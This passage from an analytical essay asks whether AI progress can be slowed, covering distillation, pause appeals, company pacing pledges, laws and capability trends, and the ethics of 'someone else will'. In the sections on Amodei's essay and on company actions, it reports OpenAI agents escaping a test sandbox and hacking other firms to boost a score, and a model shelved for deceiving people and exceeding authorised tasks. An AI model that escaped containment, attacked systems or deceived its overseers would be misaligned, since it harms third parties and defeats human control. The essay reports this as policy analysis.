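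Developers can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights. In distillation, they ask a stronger model many questions and train their own model on the answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. The White House had already accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own design changes.

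Distillation helps a company catch up much more than get ahead, since somebody has to build the stronger model first. The leaders can also make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. Chan expects these defences to hurt some Chinese developers sooner than the chip rules will, because answers from other models are most useful in the later stages of training, while the chip rules mainly affect the huge first stage of training a new flagship model. The people who spoke to Reuters said the defences have already slowed Z.AI and Moonshot. But Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautions will achieve little unless their competitors take them too.

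## What attempts to slow or restrain AI have achieved

American officials designed their chip controls to hold back China. Since 2023, other people have tried to slow AI everywhere, or at least at the leading companies. AI progress is uneven, so a few months without major advances after an appeal are weak evidence that the appeal worked. Judging an attempt's effect requires knowing what people asked for, what companies or governments then did, and what would probably have happened anyway.

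### Three public appeals

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

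No leading laboratory announced the six-month pause, and no government imposed one. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI* reports that Elon Musk backed the appeal, but he launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. No one released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. The companies were between large training runs, so the lack of a stronger model was not evidence that the appeal had worked.

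The letter may have had more influence on politics. Britain held the first international AI safety summit that November. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already worried many politicians, so the summit could well have happened without the letter.

The institute's second appeal, in October 2025, asked for prevention instead of delay. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, endorsed a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and strong public support for it. Nearly a year later, two members of Congress introduced a bill to impose such a prohibition, but no government has adopted one.

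Employees of the leading AI companies wrote the third appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It appeared in July with 1,171 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Willison, it had 1,324 by early August. The signatories argued that no company or country could bear the consequences of slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

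This was the most modest of the three requests and had by far the most influential signatories. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea in statements to CNN. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed, arguing that superintelligence shouldn't be restricted to a few institutions (Semafor, *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*).

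### From "untenable" to "we must slow"

Amodei's position changed considerably in 2026. In January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, considered its remedies more valuable than its warnings. Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe was so simple that others would find it, and that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. He didn't see how anyone could persuade those states to stop. As in his 2025 essay, he made an exception only for whatever time chip controls might gain.

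In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked other companies' computers. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

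He still thought the 2023 pause "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but people could also have used a pause in 2023 to start building the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI. The July statement, which Amodei signed, said the world lacked those tools.

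Amodei's view of authoritarian states changed much less than the two headlines suggest. He proposed three steps: each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He expected some steps to be much harder than others, and he wanted tighter chip controls in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

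The size of each lead limits what these steps can achieve. If one company is $m$ months ahead of the next and stops for $d$ months, the frontier moves back by at most the smaller of the two:

$$\text{delay} \le \min(d, m)$$

A company that slows down delays the frontier only until a rival catches up. After that, waiting longer only changes who leads. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A single company could therefore delay the frontier by a few months, and all the American companies together by up to a year. These limits aren't exact, because a company that slows down may also slow rivals who copy its models. But the extra "year or two" that Amodei wants is longer than the usual lead he describes, so his plan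 requires either China's agreement or chip controls that work better than they have so far.

### The replies

Altman agreed within hours and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's alternative is a much weaker restraint. If the danger comes from AI speeding up AI research, a model that a company keeps to itself can still add to that danger.

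President Trump rejected a call to slow AI development, though he accepted that some guardrails were possible. Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development* quotes him telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins." He later called the warnings about AI risks a hoax. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that in Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed rules could help China, while the Democrat Ro Khanna wanted a full pause on self-improving AI.

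David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected most sharply, writing that if the companies found their unreleased models so frightening, they should slow down and stop pretending they needed "anyone else's permission". The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

Sacks is right that each company can slow itself, and some have. But a company acting alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. Companies that want to slow down together may need the government's help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult. The lawmakers behind three state AI laws had already urged the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework, in a letter of 4 September from the New York State Assembly (2026).

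China was no more welcoming. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China described the call for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic". The accusation is self-interested but not absurd, because Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while also asking for tighter limits on its chips.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, a team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI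 CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The accord deals with how carefully companies develop AI and doesn't limit how fast they do it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so it probably changed little for them. It may matter more for signatories that had promised less. In September, the United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could become one of the tools that the July signatories wanted, but it doesn't yet limit the pace of AI development.

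### What companies did on their own

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked at least two companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to get a better score. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Semafor reports more narrowly that the company stopped training the model involved. A later Axios article, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development.

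OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after it disclosed the incident. Without the pause, the model might have come out in August, or the pause may have affected only a different model. OpenAI hasn't published the schedule that would show which is true.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters relayed an account that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

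The tests kept one model off the market, and customers waited perhaps a month for a better one. Some of that delay would probably have happened even without concern for public safety, since businesses don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

Anthropic made the longest delay, holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 after finding that the model could discover and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of its lead of several months as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The decision presumably delayed outsiders' access by about four months, but it did not delay the model's invention, because Anthropic had already built it.

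In November Anthropic went further and delayed development itself, moving the start of pretraining for its next model, the huge first stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

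Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The company had also disclosed the delay, of more than a month, as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches accepts that this makes the delay more likely to be real, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

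### A waiting period for self-improvement

Anthropic also began an experiment aimed at the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

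Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Supposing that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, he notes that a 14-day wait for each would total 12 weeks.

A waiting period matters more as development gets faster. Suppose there is a wait before each generation, the next generation takes 180 days to develop, and each later one takes half as long as the one before it.

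| Waiting period | Time for all six generations | Time for the sixth alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 354 days | 6 days |
| 14 days | 438 days | 20 days |
| 60 days | 714 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 894 days | 96 days |

With no wait, the sixth generation would arrive in less than a week, too soon for anyone to study the fifth. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months in total, close to the extra time Amodei says he wants. These figures exaggerate the benefit, because a company could keep using its older models for research while it waited. Someone would also have to decide which work counts as safety research, which Anthropic currently decides for itself.

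### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have reserved the right to lower their standards if a competitor does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, partly because its competitors had made no such commitment. In June it backed a pause mechanism, but only one that its rivals would join.

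One would expect these clauses from companies in the two-lab game that think racing is better than slowing down alone. The clauses allow the least careful company to weaken everyone's safeguards. A sensible argument for them is that a careful company may make nobody safer if it loses its customers to a careless one.

Companies can also copy each other's good behaviour, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's offer on outside evaluators is a fair example. But Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. Admitting evaluators also puts a company at much less of a disadvantage than delaying its next model while its rivals continue.

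### What binding rules have changed

Laws already bind AI developers in several places, although most of them don't address the pace of development.

| Law | Main duties | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Yes, since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents | No |
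| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| China's rules on generative AI, 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering many services to the public | Yes, for those services |

The clearest effects on releases came from older privacy law and from China's registration system. Italy's data protection authority caused OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks in spring 2023. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the European Union that July, months after its release in Britain and the United States, and after Irish regulators had questioned its handling of personal data. In China, Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, once officials had approved it.

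These rules changed when and where people could use a chatbot, but they didn't slow the training of better ones. China's assessments largely cover what a service may tell the public. The newer European and American rules require companies to test and disclose more, but they don't appear to have delayed the release of any frontier model. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and kept its own separate policy, which suggests that the law didn't determine how the company made its decisions.

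California nearly had a stronger law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but it was removed from the RAISE Act before the law took effect. At the time, Anthropic thought the law should aim for transparency, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. By June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block dangerous models, much as aviation officials can ground an unsafe aircraft.

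### Proposals that nobody has passed

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pacing law because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

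Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It comes closest to what the October 2025 signatories requested. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

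International proposals are at an earlier stage. The G7 leaders met AI executives in France during the summer, and in July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all 193 member states. The summer's AI summits revealed a widening divide between the US and China, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). As described so far, the compact would govern how people develop and use AI more than when they build it.

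None of these proposals can have slowed AI yet, except by making companies behave better in the hope of avoiding a law.

### What the trend lines can show

AI capabilities have kept growing quickly during these attempts. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. In March 2025, it had estimated a doubling every seven months.

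Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a similar pattern. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. It then rose from 169 (GPT-6 Astra, in September) to 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, in November), about twice the increase the earlier trend would predict for a little over two months. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, but their scores don't look like a slowdown.

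These figures show that voluntary restraint has not brought frontier progress close to a halt, but they don't rule out the smaller delays that companies have described. If capabilities keep doubling every 3.6 months, a six-week delay leaves people with a model that has a time horizon of about 21 hours when they would otherwise have one with 27. On Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress at the earlier trend's rate is about 1.6 points, less than the gap between successive leading models.

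The data also end too early to reflect Anthropic's latest decision. The company won't start the postponed training run until January 2027 at the earliest, so any effect on public models will appear later that year.

METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI models can handle doesn't show how fast AI would improve under different rules, because it comes from a period when governments imposed no direct limit on the pace and companies were investing as much as they could. It does show how far AI could advance before a new law takes effect. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act tomorrow and the trend continued, the task length would double five times before most of the act's measures began, from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work.

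### Two readings of the same record

A determinist can point out that three and a half years of appeals, promises and laws have produced no known delay longer than a few months. The one large request that companies accepted, outside evaluation, hardly slows them down. When the companies' leaders asked for a slowdown, the president refused because he feared losing to China, which is the pressure adaptationists expect to prevail. On this reading, the companies' delays, like the barriers in Barnett and colleagues' stream, only postpone the outcome.

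Their opponent can answer that nobody has tried the measure that might work, a rule binding all the July signatories. The signatories said that they couldn't slow down alone. Their failure to slow down much alone confirms this, but it doesn't show that a rule binding all of them would fail. A few people's decisions stood in the way of such rules, including one governor's veto and one president's refusal.

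Both sides expected voluntary measures to achieve little, so the small delays don't favour either view. The absence of binding limits is some evidence for determinism, because if such limits were easy to agree on, some government would probably have imposed one by now. But for most of this period the heads of the leading companies weren't asking for a slowdown, and Amodei thought in January that a substantial one was impossible. The campaign they now support is only a few months old.

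## Whether belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling, and whether it excuses anyone

Whether AI companies slow down together depends partly on whether each expects the others to. If enough people believe that nobody can stop the race, few will try, and the belief may come true as a result.

Robert Merton, the sociologist who argued that most discoveries are made independently by more than one person, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because customers hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. The rumour was false at first and came true because people acted on it. Similarly, the forecast that companies will build advanced AI is self-fulfilling only if they would have behaved differently without it. If they would have built it anyway, the forecast is simply correct.

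### How the chip industry used a forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years.

Making a new generation of chips takes many companies, including those that build the machines that print the circuits, supply the chemicals, and write the design software. A company will have nobody to sell its machine to if it finishes two years early, and will have lost its customers if it finishes two years late. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published roadmaps, which it later wrote with companies in Europe and Asia. They gave dates for each new generation up to fifteen years ahead, so that every supplier could aim for the same date.

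Suppose a supplier has to spend 1 to be ready on time, and earns 3 if all the others are ready but nothing if they aren't. Investing pays if the chance that the others will be ready is above one in three. If every supplier puts that chance at 20 per cent, none of them invests and none is ready, but if they all trust a roadmap and put it at 80 per cent, they all invest and are ready on time, as the roadmap predicted.

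A shared forecast mostly helps people do together what they already have the means and the motive to do. Moore came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep pace with it. In the late 1990s, companies trying to beat the industry's roadmap began to bring out new generations of chips every two years instead of every three. But the industry also expected processors' clock speeds to keep rising, and they stalled in the mid-2000s because the chips ran too hot. Official confidence is not enough either. The American government once planned for 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but far fewer were built.

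Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how much a model will improve with more compute and data. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that they are this generation's Moore's law. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reasons from a similar regularity in a lecture published in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*). He considers some further progress already locked in because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for future models. Investors pay for those data centres partly because they trust the trend to continue, and the data centres then extend it.

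Public promises can attract money and talent in the same way. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds that both men present the arrival of human-level AI as the next stage of history and companies like theirs as indispensable to a good result, but acknowledges that a close reading of two essays can't show whether they persuaded anyone. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) adds that promises about a vague and distant future can keep investors interested for longer because nobody can check them. That objection is somewhat weaker now that AI has met several of the predictions that people could check.

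### The genie in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined whether such talk reaches lawmakers by studying six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses, who included Altman and Amodei, gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages by theme and found three ideas that came up often among both industry witnesses and senators: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies that build it are serving American values.

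William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", because developers publish their algorithms and anyone can send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker also said nobody could put the genie back. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, compared AI to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied this outlook and that it led senators to dismiss any attempt to slow AI. The hearings clearly show that both witnesses and senators talked this way, but they are weaker evidence about who influenced whom. Booker mentioned the genie in the first hearing and Dally didn't mention it until the third, so Booker can't have got it from him. Blumenthal was also right that there would be no pause, and his pessimism didn't stop him from wanting strict rules. In September 2023,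 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced general-purpose AI to have a licence.

Dally's argument also covered less than his metaphor implied, because it applied only to algorithms and software. Advanced AI also needs chips like the ones his company designs, and the government was already restricting their export.

Leach also notices a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet warned that heavy regulation could stall it. They could reconcile these claims by saying that American rules would hold back American companies while foreign ones carried on. But then AI would be inevitable because countries compete, and governments can at least try to negotiate limits on that competition.

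### Racing because others will

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that believing advanced AI is inevitable creates competitive pressure to build it. They find an early form of this argument in a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who thought the advantage of having superhuman AI first would be so great that people would do anything to get it. Fisher and Severini conclude that if such AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

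In their view, a confident transformationalist has to defend the assumptions that intelligence doesn't require biology, that long-run history is a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They hope that recognising how hard these are to defend will give governments and companies more room to choose.

Doubting that a technology is inevitable may not make it much easier to hold back, though, because people will race to build something if they think a rival might build it first. American scientists pressed for an atomic bomb during the Second World War partly because they feared, without being sure, that Germany would build one first. Germany had given up on a large bomb programme in 1942, but the fear still helped to produce the American bomb.

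In the game between two AI labs, once racing is dangerous enough, the outcome depends on what each lab expects the other to do. When the extra loss from racing, $L$, is 2, two labs will race if each sees a 40 per cent chance of the other going slowly, but the same labs will go slowly if each sees a 60 per cent chance. A lab that is certain its rival will race also races, however large $L$ is, because it expects the loss either way. Convincing both labs that a race is inevitable will therefore start one, even if it is very dangerous.

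A forecast can also prompt people to act in ways that make it false. President Kennedy used his warning about the spread of nuclear weapons to seek support for a ban on nuclear tests.

Dafoe is wary of the opposite mistake, overestimating what people can change. He acknowledges that critics have long accused determinists of making citizens feel that they couldn't have a different technology. But he told 80,000 Hours that nobody should equip people who want to shape history "with a naive model of what's possible". He thinks history isn't the sum of everyone's efforts, because a social system can push back as hard as people push it. He would rather people put their effort where its effects will last.

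Dafoe is right that false hope wastes effort. But in the game with two labs, each lab's distrust of the other is part of what makes the outcome hard to change, and people can reduce that distrust, for example by letting inspectors check what both labs are doing. Dafoe's career suggests that he thinks some things are easier to change than others. He left the research centre he had founded and joined DeepMind to advise its leaders, because he thinks a great deal depends on who is present at pivotal moments.

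Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving. But he called it "lazy" to assume that it is inevitable and that the only task is to develop it safely, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. The next day he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leadership mattered more than ever, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

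Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang had named no alternative and hadn't said that Meta would slow down (Common Dreams). Wang did mention that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all the labs to use most of their compute for customers rather than for self-improving AI. Fithian's criticism still seems fair, because rivals will only expect Meta to hold back if it makes a promise they can check.

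### "Someone else will"

The belief in inevitability also affects how people judge their own work. Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He told *Time* magazine that there was an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among his colleagues, who accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their own part as safely as they could (Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*). He ended his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, by asking researchers whether they should shrug and say it's happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

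One excuse for building a technology is that if I don't build it, someone else will, so my choice makes no difference and I'm doing nothing wrong. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), where he separated the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter from the claim that somebody else would make the same contribution.

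Glover argued against the first by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans, and the villagers go hungry. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers lose just as much, but now no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thought it absurd to consider the second raid innocent for that reason. He proposed dividing the harm, so that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of it.

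The same reasoning applies to a large research team. Suppose a thousand people work on a model that adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is 82 million expected deaths, or 82,000 for each member of the team. None of them could identify their own contribution to the risk, but it would be strange to treat it as zero.

Glover's bean example doesn't refute the second claim. If another bandit will take the place of anyone who stays at home, the villagers go hungry whatever one bandit decides. Glover was wary of people who refuse only to avoid guilt themselves, but he also thought they overlook the side effects of refusing, such as the example they set. For AI, much depends on whether someone else would actually take the place of a person who refuses.

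When somebody leaves AI research altogether, companies compete for the people who remain and pay rises a little. The higher pay attracts newcomers, but it also makes companies hire fewer people. If a 1 per cent rise in pay increases the supply of qualified people by $S$ per cent and reduces the number companies want by $D$ per cent, then for each person who leaves, total employment in the field falls by

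$$\frac{D}{D+S}$$

If $D$ is 1, the field loses only a fifth of a person when potential recruits are plentiful ($S$ is 4), but four-fifths when they are scarce ($S$ is 0.25).

Drago thinks recruits are very scarce. He reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, and that the researcher accepted only after Meta reportedly added another half billion. No company would pay that if the next candidate were nearly as good. But such offers are evidence only about a few top researchers, and companies may be paying partly to keep them away from rivals. Most employees are easier to replace, and AI could make nearly everyone more so, since Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026.

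Drago sees another inconsistency in Mechanize, which tells recruits that full automation is inevitable but asks them to help hasten it. If its founders really thought people made no difference, he argues, they wouldn't need to recruit anyone. He compares them to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one, and to Calvin, who believed in predestination but kept preaching.

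They have a partial answer, because they think the outcome is fixed but the date isn't. That position is consistent, but it no longer excuses them. If their employees can speed up the arrival of automation's benefits, they can speed up its dangers too, and they can't take credit for the benefits while denying responsibility for the dangers.

A person who leaves a project may also do something useful elsewhere. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its own. He is usually described as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. The project continued without him, and his resignation mattered mainly because of what he did afterwards. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

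### Careful people at the front

The best defence of staying is that a careful developer makes things better than a careless one would, not that one person makes no difference. Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can get a job in a laboratory that makes chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams used the case against utilitarians, who would tell George to accept and give his convictions little weight.

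Coxon says that people at Anthropic reason much like those utilitarians. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) quotes him as saying that they understand the danger but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to do it themselves. Clark makes a milder version of the argument, that slowing AI would probably be good if everyone did it, but that competition will continue without a coordinated global slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, has stayed although he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He considers the risk from present models low.

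This defence depends on how much the careful company's entry increases the danger from every company in the race. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careless company would cause a catastrophe 20 per cent of the time if it reached superintelligence first, and a careful one 10 per cent. If the careful company enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 per cent. But a strong new competitor leaves everyone less time for safety work. If its entry makes each company a third more likely to cause a catastrophe, the overall risk returns to 20 per cent. If the increase is any larger, the careful company does harm by taking part, even though it is the safer of the two.

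Nobody has measured that increase. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. But he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew, and thought people were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition already makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had been partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face.

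Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, rejects the defence in an open letter to researchers at the leading companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026 (Bengio, 2026). He objects that every American company thinks it has to build advanced AI first because only it will use the technology morally. They can't all be right, and each company's employees are badly placed to judge whether theirs is the exception. Bengio admits that he once made a similar mistake, telling himself that the dangers were remote and that others would fix them in time.

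Money makes such a mistake more tempting. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* notes, in a later interview with Bengio, that Anthropic's stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires. Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. That makes him more credible, but it doesn't mean the people who stayed were wrong.

Bengio concedes that employees have reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources the public lacks. But he argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of releasing the next model. He also uses the letter to recruit for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and for groups like it. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

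His advice is strongest for people like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable. If they are hard to replace, leaving slows the company down, and if they aren't, staying achieves little. The advice is weaker for safety researchers, because if they all left, their companies might continue at nearly the same speed with less care. Benton found a compromise by joining the independent evaluator METR. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that Benton wants companies to disclose near-misses and any progress towards AI that improves itself. Outside evaluators need this information, but companies have so far been reluctant to share all of it.

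Employees who stay can also object. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that pressure from employees has achieved a good deal for modest effort, partly because companies fear losing staff. That fear depends on some people actually leaving, so resignations give more influence to colleagues who stay and complain, in addition to depriving the company of labour.

### What a year of delay is worth

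Even if the determinists are right that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone does, delaying it could save lives if people used the time to make it safer. But if superintelligence could cure diseases, people who could have been cured would die during the delay.

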